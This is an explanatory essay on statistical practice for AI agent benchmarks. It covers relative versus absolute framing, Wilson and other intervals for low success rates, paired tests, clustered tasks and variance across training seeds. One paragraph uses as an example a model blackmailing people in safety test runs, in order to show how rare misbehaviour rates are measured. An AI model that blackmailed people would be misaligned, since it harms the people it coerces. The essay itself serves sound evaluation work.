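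Relative figures also make harms look larger. Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills (2004), in *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*, interviewed 952 adults in Michigan by telephone about a hypothetical drug that prevents a bone disease. At first, 66.8% would have recommended it to a female friend. That share fell after they heard that the drug increased the risk of breast cancer, and it fell significantly more when the interviewer gave the increase in relative terms.

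There is less evidence that medical authors often use different formats for benefits and harms. *Systematic reviews experience major limitations in reporting absolute effects* (2015) examined 202 reviews, of which 73 gave an absolute effect for the outcome that mattered most to patients. Among reviews with absolute figures for both benefits and harms, 12.3% gave only absolute figures for harms, the mismatch that makes a treatment look better, while 6.8% gave only absolute figures for benefits. If these percentages refer to the 73 reviews, they represent nine and five reviews, a difference that could easily be chance.

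Leaving out absolute figures altogether is much more common. *Historical Review of the Use of Relative Risk Statistics*, which criticises how researchers have promoted cholesterol-lowering drugs, cites a survey by Schwartz and colleagues of four leading medical journals. In that survey, 68% of papers gave only the relative risk in the abstract, and only about half gave the absolute risk anywhere. Without the absolute risk, readers may be unable to compare benefits with harms.

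Reports on agents can mix formats in the same way. If variant C costs ten cents more per attempt, "50% more successes for ten cents more" states the benefit in relative terms and the cost in absolute terms. It sounds like a better bargain than the equivalent "five dollars for each extra success".

### The British pill warning of 1995

In October 1995 the Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the British government, warned that "third-generation" contraceptive pills carried twice as high a risk of blood clots in the veins as older pills. According to The Independent's *The risks of telling all*, the committee put the rate for women on the newer pills at 1.5 cases per 10,000. If that was double the rate for older pills, the newer ones caused fewer than one extra case per 10,000 women. The Independent's *A bitter pill to swallow* put the risk of a clot during pregnancy at twice the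 risk on a third-generation pill.

The committee had advised women on the newer types of pill to see their doctors, and said that nobody needed to stop taking the pill. Some women stopped anyway, as the MP Jeremy Bray told the House of Commons the following June (Hansard, 1996). In Bristol, a survey found that 12% of women had stopped immediately, and the health authority reported a 100% rise in abortions. A later report, covered by The Independent, estimated that the alert had led to 30,000 more conceptions and 10,000 more abortions than expected. The warning may therefore have raised some women's overall risk of a clot.

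It is less clear how the additional pregnancies came about. *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use* (1997) used a database of British prescriptions and found that the number of women on the pill hardly changed. Six months after the warning, the share of women who no longer had a prescription was the same as in the equivalent period a year earlier. Women mostly switched to older types of pill, which may fail if the switch is made incorrectly, according to the study. These findings do not rule out the higher estimates, because a woman who stopped for a few weeks and then returned to the pill could have become pregnant in between without being counted as having stopped at six months. But they do suggest that mass abandonment of the pill is too simple an explanation.

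The medical claim behind the warning was also disputed. *A Tale as Old as Time* recounts that by the end of 1998, three major studies without funding from pill manufacturers had found a higher risk of clots with the newer pills, while three studies with such funding had not. A later French study, *Estimate of Venous Thromboembolism and Related-Deaths*, treats the higher risk as established by research since 1995. The doubling was probably a real effect, so the case suggests that even a correct relative figure can leave people with a poor idea of their own risk.

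But the case is weak evidence that the relative format caused the harm. No comparable group of women received the same warning in absolute terms, and an official alert about blood clots might have frightened people in any wording. The estimate of 30,000 conceptions also depends on a forecast of how many there would have been without the warning. And if the newspaper's account is correct, the committee did announce an absolute rate, but it evidently wasn't the figure that people remembered.

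### From medicine to AI papers

Given these experiments, it is reasonable to expect that "variant C is 50% better" will impress readers more than "variant C succeeded in 6% of attempts, compared with 4% for the baseline". But we can't use the 0.66 from Cochrane's review, or the 20 points from the statin trial, to estimate how large the difference will be for AI researchers.

There is only weak evidence that AI researchers' familiarity with numbers would protect them from the influence of relative figures. Doctors were affected much like everyone else, and in the trial by Carling and colleagues, where 63% of participants had at least 17 years of education, skill with numbers made little difference. *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students*, a study of students and junior doctors in Argentina, found that training partly reduced several effects of wording.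 It studied framing in general, so its evidence about relative figures is indirect.

The information available to readers probably matters more. The Swiss doctors had a single sentence about each result and could not look up the rates. Someone who reads a whole paper on variant C can find the 4% and 6% in a table, but someone who reads only the abstract or an announcement may be in the same position as those doctors. The medical evidence applies most directly to readers in that position.

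A success rate that starts near zero can rise by 400% or more, but a risk can fall by at most 100%, so the medical experiments on risk reductions did not test figures that large. A 400% gain might impress people far more than a 50% gain, or it might make them suspicious. Claims that a method has reduced misbehaviour are closer to the medical case, because they also describe a fall in the rate of something harmful.

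Charts may have a similar influence. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that differences look larger in graphics that show only the people affected than in graphics that also show everyone else. A bar chart of success rates with an axis that ends at 8% leaves out most of the failures and makes C's bar look much taller than the baseline's. On an axis that runs to 100%, both bars would be very short. The shorter axis makes the difference easier to read, which is a reason to use it, provided that the rates are printed beside the bars.

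A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give AI engineers the same result in one of two wordings, chosen at random, and ask whether they would adopt the method at a stated cost. A third wording with a confidence interval would be worth adding, because the medical research offers little evidence on how to present uncertainty. None of the articles in the review by Benda and colleagues examined this. Bucher and colleagues planned to include confidence intervals in their questionnaires, but dropped them because most of the hospital doctors in a trial run were not familiar with them.

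## How precise is a low success rate measured on a few hundred tasks?

In the invented study, the baseline's second checkpoint solved 8 of 200 tasks. The choice of tasks matters because people usually read a benchmark score as an estimate of how often an agent succeeds on tasks of that kind, and another 200 tasks would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the tasks on a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool. The methods below estimate how far a score might be from the agent's success rate over the whole pool. They take the checkpoints as given, so they don't account for variation between training runs.

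The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which for a success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of tasks. For 8 successes in 200 tasks, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval (±1.96 standard errors) is 1.3% to 6.7%. An error bar of ±1 standard error is about half as wide and covers the true rate only about 68% of the time, so a chart needs to state which kind it shows. The blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* criticizes AI companies for often leaving this unclear.

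### Why the normal interval fails near zero

Statisticians call this the normal interval, or Wald interval. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Because the interval's width is calculated from the observed rate, an agent that happens to solve unusually few tasks gets both an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow.

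Suppose an agent with a true success rate of 4% is tested on 200 tasks. In 9.5% of such tests, it solves four or fewer tasks, and the whole 95% normal interval lies below 4%. Less often, the whole interval lies above 4%. Overall, the interval contains the true rate 89.8% of the time instead of 95%. Yet this case satisfies a common textbook rule, which allows the normal formula when at least five successes and five failures are expected.

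Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that such rules are unreliable and that more data can make the coverage worse. With a true rate of 0.5%, the interval covers it 94.5% of the time for 591 attempts but only 79.2% of the time for 592. The drop comes from studies with exactly one success, which make up about 15% of the total. Their interval just reaches 0.5% with 591 attempts but stops just short of it with 592.

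The formula can also give impossible answers. The baseline solved web-form tasks in 2 of 120 attempts, and the normal interval for that rate starts at −0.6%. If an agent solves nothing, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the test had proved that the agent can never succeed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both faults on a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions.

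Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests of agents with true success rates anywhere from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, 95% normal intervals covered the true rate 92.5% of the time. This figure is an average over all success rates, most of them far from zero. Coverage is lower for an agent with a true success rate of 4%, even with 200 tasks.

### Intervals that work for rare successes

Three other intervals avoid these faults, and standard statistical software can calculate all of them.

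The Wilson interval contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, but it calculates the standard error from the candidate rate instead of the observed rate. With z = 1.96, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities. For 8 successes, its lower limit is the success rate at which 8 or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which 8 or fewer would have that probability. The interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary.

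The Jeffreys interval comes from Bayesian statistics, which starts with a probability distribution for the unknown rate and updates it with the data. For the Jeffreys interval, that starting distribution is a beta with both parameters equal to 0.5. After 8 successes and 192 failures, the parameters become 8.5 and 192.5, and the interval is the middle 95% of the updated distribution.

| Method | 8 of 200 tasks | 0 of 15 tasks |
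|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.3% to 6.7% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 2.0% to 7.7% | 0% to 20.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 1.7% to 7.7% | 0% to 21.8% |
| Jeffreys | 1.9% to 7.4% | 0% to 15.2% |

For 8 of 200, the three better intervals nearly agree, and all have a higher upper limit than the normal interval. If the true rate is 4%, the Wilson interval contains it in 95.6% of 200-attempt tests. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for 40 attempts or fewer. For larger samples, they suggest the simpler method of adding two successes and two failures to the data and then using the normal formula, which gives 1.9% to 7.9% for 8 of 200.

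The choice between these methods matters much less than avoiding the normal interval. With any of them, a score of 4% on 200 tasks could come from an agent whose true success rate is anywhere from 2% to over 7%.

### An agent that solves nothing

When an agent fails all n tasks in a benchmark, the rule of three puts its highest plausible true success rate at approximately 3/n. An agent with true success rate p fails n independent tasks in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule comes from setting this probability to 5% and solving for p.

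The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which AI developers use as a benchmark, has 15 problems. A score of 0 out of 15 is therefore compatible with a true success rate as high as roughly 20%. The exact limit is 18%, as the approximation is slightly high for so few tasks. If no tasks succeed out of 200, the limit falls to 1.5%, and out of 600, to 0.5%.

The same rule applies to misbehaviour. If a model never blackmails anyone in 300 test runs, its true blackmail rate on such tests could still be 1%. Rates slightly above zero are also hard to measure precisely. Three cases in 300 runs give a rate of 1%, with a Wilson interval of 0.3% to 2.9%. If the rate had been 19% before a change in training, the reduction could be anywhere from about 7-fold to 56-fold, even ignoring the uncertainty in the 19%.

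### Comparing 6% with 4%

Variant C succeeded in 36 of 600 attempts and the baseline in 24 of 600, which gives a risk ratio of 1.5. Statisticians calculate the interval for a ratio on the logarithmic scale, where halving and doubling are equally far from no change. With x successes in n attempts for the variant and y in m for the baseline, the standard error of the logarithm is

√(1/x − 1/n + 1/y − 1/m).

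For C this is 0.257. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, so the interval runs from 0.405 − 1.96 × 0.257 to 0.405 + 1.96 × 0.257. Exponentiating these limits gives a risk ratio between 0.91 and 2.48, so the interval for the 50% relative gain runs from −9% to +148%.

The standard error of the absolute gain is √(v(1 − v)/n + b(1 − b)/m), where v and b are again the variant's and the baseline's rates. C's gain is 2.0 points, with an interval from about −0.5 to 4.5. The p-value is about 0.11, so the gain is not statistically significant. This doesn't show that C is useless, because the data are consistent both with C more than doubling the success rate and with C slightly lowering it.

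Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for such comparisons, partly because they also give the probability that one agent is better. If every success rate is assumed equally likely before seeing the data, the probability that C's true rate exceeds the baseline's is about 94%. That sounds more encouraging than a p-value of 0.11, but it comes from the same counts and is not adjusted for the group having picked C as the best of four variants.

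When success is rare, the terms 1/n and 1/m in the formula for the ratio are tiny, so the ratio's precision depends almost entirely on the two numbers of successes, especially the smaller one. A hard benchmark therefore needs many tasks to produce enough successes. For web forms, 12 successes against 2 give a ratio of 6, with an interval from 1.4 to 26.

All these calculations treat the 600 attempts with each method as independent, although they cover only 200 tasks, which both methods attempted.

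### When one of the counts is zero

Suppose a variant solves 4 of 200 tasks and the baseline solves none. The risk ratio and its standard error are then undefined. The normal interval for the absolute gain runs from 0.1 to 3.9 points, but it excludes zero only because the formula gives the baseline a standard error of zero.

Fisher's exact test avoids this mistake. It takes the four successes as given and calculates how often chance would put all of them on the same side. This would happen about 12% of the time, so the result is not significant. If the baseline solves no tasks, a variant would have to solve six on a benchmark of this size to reach a p-value below 0.05. Bowyer and colleagues note that the test is overly cautious in small samples, so it will miss some real gains.

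A continuity correction makes it possible to calculate a ratio. Adding half a success and half a failure to each side gives 4.5 to 0.5, or a ratio of 9. But the ratio depends heavily on the size of the correction. Adding one instead of a half gives 5, and adding a tenth gives 41. The interval around the 9, from 0.5 to 166, describes the data more fairly than the ratio alone.

Reporting the two counts and the absolute gain is usually better than reporting a ratio. The gain here is 2 points, and Newcombe's method, which combines two Wilson intervals into an interval for the difference, gives a range from −0.2 to 5.0 points. This agrees with the exact test.

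### Two agents on the same tasks

If two agents attempt the same tasks, a researcher can compare them task by task. Easy tasks tend to be easy for both agents, and pairing the results removes this shared variation. McNemar's test does this for success-or-failure results, using only the tasks on which one agent succeeded and the other failed. It checks whether those tasks split between the agents more unevenly than coin tosses would.

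C's first checkpoint solved 17 tasks, and the baseline's second solved 8. Comparing these two favors C and is meant only to show the arithmetic. The p-value depends on how many tasks both checkpoints solved.

| Solved by both | Only by C | Only by the baseline | Exact p-value | Mid-p value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 13 | 4 | 0.049 | 0.031 |
| 0 | 17 | 8 | 0.108 | 0.076 |

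The mid-p value counts only half the probability of the observed split, which makes the test less conservative. The totals are 17 and 8 in every row, but the evidence ranges from strong to weak. Readers can't tell which row applies if a paper reports only the totals, so researchers should publish the result for each task.

Miller gives a more general formula, which also works for scores that are averages of several attempts:

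paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r),

where SE_A and SE_B are the two agents' standard errors and r is the correlation between their scores on individual tasks. The higher the correlation, the smaller the standard error of the difference.

The benefit of pairing varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang in which paired analysis could be several times more powerful. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions and found a smaller benefit. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3, roughly the reduction expected from adding 50% more questions, but the number of significant comparisons was 5 out of 15 with or without it. When both agents have already attempted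 the same tasks, pairing requires no extra runs, so there is little reason not to use it.

### Which methods held up in simulations

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested many intervals and significance tests on small evaluations, mostly of 15 to 100 items. The simulated pass rates ranged from 2% to 98%, and Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results. The work led to evalstats, a free program that chooses a suitable method for the user's data. These are results for 95% intervals on simulated pass-or-fail data:

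| Interval | Used for | Average coverage | Lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | One rate | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| Jeffreys | One rate | 95.6% | 89.0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | One rate | 97.6% | 95.0% |
| Normal | One rate | 82.6% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap | One rate | 82.5% | 16.6% |
| Bonett-Price | Paired difference | 97.9% | 91.7% |
| Bayesian, paired | Paired difference | 97.4% | 89.0% |
| Bootstrap | Paired difference | 78.1% | 1.0% |

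The bootstrap is popular because it needs no formula. It draws results at random from the observed ones, allowing repeats, until it has a new sample of the same size. It does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting success rates as the interval. If every observed attempt failed, every new sample contains only failures, so the interval contains only zero. An agent with a 2% success rate will fail all of ten tasks about 82% of the time, which explains how coverage can fall so low. With a few successes, the new samples' rates spread around the observed rate much as the normal formula assumes, so the bootstrap has the same weakness. For paired pass-or-fail results, no version of the bootstrap reached 95% average coverage, even with 100 items.

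The Bonett-Price interval uses the same two counts as McNemar's test: the number of tasks that only the variant solved and the number that only the baseline solved. It adds one to each count and two to the total number of tasks, then applies the normal-approximation formula for a paired difference. In the middle row of the McNemar table, where C alone solved 13 tasks and the baseline alone solved 4, the interval for the gain is 0.3 to 8.6 percentage points.

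Arawjo also measured each test's false positive rate, which is how often it found a difference when there was none. For a test at the 5% level, this rate should be at most 5%. The mid-p version of McNemar's test had a rate of 1.9% on average and 7.7% in the worst case. The exact version had lower rates, 1.0% and 5.3%, but it detected fewer real differences (28% compared with 33%). Bootstrap tests had worst-case rates of 7% to 19%, depending on the version.

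Brown, Bowyer and Arawjo, with their colleagues, all endorse the Wilson interval for a single rate. Arawjo also recommends the Bonett-Price interval for a paired difference and McNemar's mid-p test for a p-value. The paired Bayesian method in the table comes from Bowyer and colleagues, who found that it performed best in their simulations. Arawjo found that its worst cases were slightly worse than those of Bonett-Price and that it got worse beyond about 125 items, which would rule it out for a benchmark of 200.

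### Tasks that resemble each other

These methods still assume that each task provides separate evidence. Many benchmarks contain clusters of related tasks, such as several questions about one text or several bugs in one program. An agent that solves one task in a cluster is more likely to solve the others, so ten related tasks provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a student simulates a million data packets in one run of a network and reports a million independent observations instead of one.

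Miller proposed correcting for this with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + S/n²).

S is the sum, over every ordered pair of different tasks in the same cluster, of the product of the two tasks' deviations from the average score. If related tasks tend to succeed or fail together, S is positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. On another reading test, RACE-H, it rose by only 10%.

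When all clusters have the same size m, the variance (the square of the standard error) is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the consequences on mathematics problems generated from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one sample to the next. With only ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and intervals that ignored the templates covered the true score only 51% of the time. The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, where the clusters are software projects. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of from the whole benchmark raised the variation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

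Clustered methods need a reasonable number of clusters. Qiu tried a bootstrap that resamples whole software projects. With two projects, its 95% intervals covered the true score 53% of the time. With one, they never did, because a single project contains no information about how projects differ. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier agents' published results on the same benchmark and widens the interval accordingly.

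In the invented study, the three attempts at each task also form a cluster. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2, so the 600 attempts are equivalent to 300 independent ones and the interval for C's gain widens to between −1.5 and 5.5 points. But C and the baseline attempted the same tasks. If their average scores on individual tasks also have a correlation of 0.5, pairing the scores by task narrows the interval to between −0.5 and 4.5 points, almost the same as in the simple calculation. The simple calculation may therefore give an interval that is too narrow or too wide, and we can't tell which without the results for individual tasks.

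Domains could also be treated as clusters. C's gains in the five domains were 8.3, 0, 0.8, 0 and 0.8 points. Treating these as five independent observations gives an average gain of 2.0 points with an interval from −2.4 to 6.4. This calculation is right for someone who treats the five domains as a random sample of office work and wants to know about other domains, but too cautious for someone who cares only about these five. Qiu found a similar contrast on another mathematics benchmark, where ordinary intervals covered the true score 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from sample to sample, and 99% of the time when it stayed fixed.

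### How many attempts a two-point gain requires

A researcher can estimate before a study how many attempts it needs. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent attempts with each method is about

7.85 × [b(1 − b) + v(1 − v)] / (v − b)².

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Distinguishing a 6% success rate from a 4% one takes about 1,860 attempts with each method. The table applies the formula to other baseline rates with the same 50% relative gain.

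| Baseline | Variant | Attempts with each method |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,750 |
| 4% | 6% | 1,860 |
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 40% | 60% | 94 |

With 600 attempts, the invented study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true rise from 4% to 6%. That chance would have been 80% if C's true rate had been about 7.8%, nearly double the baseline's.

Pairing can reduce the number of tasks needed. If C solved every task the baseline solved and another 2% of tasks, about 400 shared tasks would be enough. Pairing would not help if the two agents solved entirely different tasks.

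More attempts at the same tasks help only up to a point, because they average out the luck of single attempts but not the luck of which tasks are on the benchmark. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, the smallest gain that the test can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one attempt per question to 7.5 with ten. The same formula gives a limit of 6.6 points with unlimited attempts, so detecting smaller gains requires more tasks. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, which is reasonable for short questions but may be too expensive when each task takes an agent a long time.

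### When a small study finds a significant gain

A small study that reaches significance will probably exaggerate the gain. Suppose C's true gain is 2 points and many groups repeat the study with 600 attempts per method. A result is significant only if the observed gain is at least about 2.5 points, so every group that reports a significant gain overestimates it, and their average estimate is about 3.3 points. With 200 attempts per method, the threshold rises to 4.3 points and the average significant result is about 5.4 points, nearly three times the true gain. Against a baseline of 4%, that is a relative gain of 135% instead of 50%.

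Gelman and Carlin called this a type M (magnitude) error in *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014). They recommended estimating the likely exaggeration from a realistic guess about the true effect. The guess should come from outside the study because the study's own estimate may already be inflated. For agents, it could be based on the gains that similar methods have achieved on larger benchmarks.

The problem is probably common. *evalci* (2026), which describes another program for comparing language models, cites Card and colleagues' 2020 finding that many standard language benchmarks were too small to detect gains of the size that papers claimed on them. If journals and readers mostly notice significant results, many of the published gains on such benchmarks will be overestimates. A later study that correctly measured C's gain as two points might then look like a failed replication.

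## How much do results change between training seeds and repeated runs?

Variant C's three checkpoints solved 8.5%, 4.5% and 5.0% of the tasks, although the group trained and tested them in the same way. The intervals in the previous section treat these checkpoints as fixed, so they leave out any variation in training. C's first checkpoint may have learned something the other two did not, or it may just have been lucky in the test.

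### Luck in testing and luck in training

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, separate these two kinds of luck. They study agent evolution, in which a system repeatedly rewrites an agent's prompts, notes or code while the model's weights stay fixed, but the same mathematics applies to training. Suppose someone could test a checkpoint endlessly on the same tasks. Its average score would be its true rate on that benchmark. The variance of a single observed score is then

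Var(score) = σ² + τ².

Here σ² is the variance of results from single evaluation runs around a checkpoint's true success rate, and τ² is the variance in true success rate across checkpoints from the same method.

For the claim "this checkpoint is better", only σ² matters. For "this method is better", both matter, because each training run produces a different checkpoint. If researchers train R checkpoints and evaluate each one M times, the variance of the method's average score is

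(τ² + σ²/M) / R.

More evaluation runs shrink only the σ² part. Even with unlimited testing, three checkpoints leave a variance of τ²/3.

*Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two rewards, using three seeds for each, and measured how much each model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. With the accuracy reward, the effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 across the three seeds. Each result was statistically significant within its own run, so a study with only one seed could have reported a significant effect in either direction. More testing of the same checkpoints would not have shown what the reward usually does.

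Researchers have to evaluate each checkpoint more than once to estimate the two variances. The variance of a checkpoint's repeated scores estimates σ². The variance of the checkpoints' average scores estimates τ² + σ²/M, so subtracting σ²/M leaves τ². The invented group evaluated each checkpoint only once, so it cannot estimate the two separately. If C had a 6% chance of success on every task, luck in testing alone would give its scores a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and three scores would differ at least as much as C's about one time in five. The gap between 17 and 9 solved tasks could therefore come from luck in testing, a real difference between checkpoints, or both.

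### Why pooling attempts overstates precision

The previous section's simple interval for C's gain, from −0.5 to 4.5 points, treats the 600 attempts as independent. But each checkpoint made 200 of them, and those 200 all depend on what that checkpoint learned, so the interval leaves out τ².

Even a weak correlation between attempts from the same checkpoint matters when each checkpoint has many attempts. With 200 attempts per checkpoint and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.01, or about 3, so the 600 attempts would carry about as much information as 200 independent ones. At a success rate of 6%, a correlation of 0.01 means that the checkpoints' true success rates have a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points.

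Pooling repeated attempts at the same task causes a similar problem. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested agents up to 64 times per question on the GAIA and FRAMES benchmarks. They measured the intraclass correlation, which is the share of total variance that comes from differences between questions. The rest comes from an agent passing a question on one attempt and failing it on another. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES.

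The lowest value belonged to GPT-4o with web search on GAIA's 26 hardest questions, where it succeeded in only 6.6% of attempts. Pooling all 1,664 attempts gives a standard error of 0.6 points. But the variance of an average over n tasks with T attempts each is

between-task variance / n + within-task variance / (nT),

and here that gives a standard error of about 2.7 points, more than four times as large. Mustahsan and colleagues print both formulas, although the pooled one is wrong for anyone who wants to know how the agent would do on other questions of this kind.

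They also advise trusting an accuracy gain only if the intraclass correlation rises too. This seems too strict. If a variant raised the chance of success on every task from 5% to 50%, the correlation would be zero before and after, despite the large gain.

### Variant C with three seeds

Treating each checkpoint's score as one observation is a simple way to account for variation between training seeds and between repeated runs. The invented study then has three observations per method instead of 600.

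| Method | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.5%, 4.0%, 4.5% | 4.0% | 0.5 points | 2.8% to 5.2% |
| Variant C | 8.5%, 4.5%, 5.0% | 6.0% | 2.2 points | 0.6% to 11.4% |

These are t-intervals, which account for having to estimate the standard deviation from the same few scores. They replace the usual multiplier of 1.96 with one from the t-distribution that depends on the degrees of freedom, which for a single mean is the number of seeds minus one. The multiplier is 12.7 for two seeds, 4.30 for three, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten.

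The standard error of C's gain is √(2.18²/3 + 0.5²/3), or 1.29 points. Because the two methods' spreads look very different, a cautious analyst would use two degrees of freedom, the number for each method alone. The interval is then 2.0 ± 4.30 × 1.29, or −3.6 to 7.6 points. With a baseline of 4%, that ranges from losing almost all of the successes to nearly tripling them. Welch's method, which estimates the degrees of freedom from the data, gives 2.2 and an interval from about −3.1 to 7.1. If both methods are assumed to have the same true spread, there are four degrees of freedom and the interval narrows to between −1.6 and 5.6, but three scores per method are too few to check that assumption.

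All of these intervals also assume that the scores roughly follow a bell curve, which a permutation test does not. There are 20 ways to divide the six scores into two groups of three, and four of them produce a difference at least as large as the observed one in either direction, so the p-value is 0.20. With three seeds per method, this test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, even if every checkpoint of one method beats every checkpoint of the other. With four seeds per method, the minimum is 0.03.

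### What "mean ± standard deviation over three seeds" means

Papers often summarise results like C's as "6.0 ± 2.2% over three seeds". If 2.2 is the standard deviation, it measures the scatter of individual scores, not the margin of error of the mean. To get a 95% interval for the mean from three seeds, a reader has to multiply the standard deviation by 4.30/√3, or about 2.5, which turns ±2.2 into ±5.4.

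The standard deviation is very uncertain. With three seeds, a 95% interval for its true value runs from about half to more than six times the observed value. The baseline's 0.5 points could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't justify calling the baseline "more stable". The summary also mixes σ² with τ², and if the "seeds" were only evaluation runs of one checkpoint, it contains no information about training.

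Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, state that their ± is the sample standard deviation over three training seeds. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, their method raised the average success of a 7-billion-parameter model from 80.73 ± 1.52% to 81.20 ± 5.02%. With two degrees of freedom, the 95% interval for this gain of 0.47 points runs from about −12.6 to 13.5, so this result alone is almost no evidence of whether the method helps in that setting. The whole study is more persuasive because the average rose in all six combinations of model and environment, which would happen by chance about once in 64 times if the method made no difference.

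### How much repeated evaluations differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary between repeated runs. They tested three models in two pieces of agent software at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. They ran each of these twelve configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The highest and lowest scores within a configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

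Scores still varied between runs when the temperature was set to zero. In theory the model then always chooses the most likely next word, but small numerical differences in how the computer runs the model can change that choice. Qwen3-32B scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% at this setting. Two of its attempts to change Django, a web framework, were identical until the model wrote that it would "search for" a piece of code in one and "check" the source code in the other. In the first attempt it then searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory and succeeded.

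Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, researchers need about 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point gain with 80% power, and 36 to detect a 1-point gain. These numbers are for comparing fixed agents on a fixed set of tasks. Comparing training methods also involves τ² and needs new checkpoints as well as new runs.

On a harder benchmark, the noise may be smaller in points but larger relative to the score. An agent with a 4% chance of solving each of 200 tasks has a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs, a third of its success rate. If it instead solves the same eight tasks every time, the standard deviation is zero. Only repeated runs can show which case is closer to the agent's actual behavior.

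### How much repetitions of a whole method differ

Zeng and colleagues repeated the whole process of improving an agent, called an evolution run, usually eight times for each combination of method, model and benchmark. Their study covers seven methods, six models and four benchmarks, with 1,030 evolution runs and more than two million test attempts. The standard deviation ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 points for evaluation noise (σ) and from zero to 12.3 points between evolution runs (τ).

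The value of τ can differ greatly even between similar methods. With GPT-5.4 nano on a spreadsheet benchmark, τ was 0.8 points for Meta-Harness and 12.2 points for AHE, although both methods rewrite the agent's own code and had almost the same evaluation noise. A researcher therefore cannot assume that a new method will be as stable as the last one.

Zeng and colleagues then compared this noise with the gains that researchers report. In 171 results from nine papers, the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of these results came with an estimate of variance, and only six were averages over more than one evolution run. The number of runs per method needed to detect a given gain with 80% power is

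N = 2 × 7.85 × (τ² + σ²) / gain²,

where 7.85 is the same constant as in the previous section. For a gain of 3.4 points, this gives about 5 runs on SpreadsheetBench, 10 on OfficeQA (questions about government documents), 19 on ALFWorld (simulated household jobs) and 23 on Terminal-Bench (work at a computer's command line). For a gain of 1.2 points, at the lower quartile of published margins, Terminal-Bench would need 181.

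They also simulated results tables with only one run per method. The best of four methods ranked first in 51% to 73% of these tables on the first three benchmarks and in 33% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 25% for guessing. This shows that a typical published gain can be too small to detect with a single run. The study doesn't show how large τ is when researchers train a model, because the models' weights never changed.

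Results also vary when an agent repeats a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent software and model 52 times each on the same task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. Results varied more between runs of the same pairing than the averages did between pairings. When they compared three runs of one pairing with three of another, the weaker pairing did better 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the pairings apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. This is an extreme case, because a benchmark with hundreds of tasks averages out much of the luck on individual tasks.

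### Large gains that repeat for the wrong reason

More runs protect against chance but not against a flaw in the benchmark that affects every run. Zeng and colleagues found gains of 10 to 40 points on some benchmarks, far too large to be noise. To find the source, they took the original agent and added only the one-sentence instruction that seemed most responsible. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, this recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

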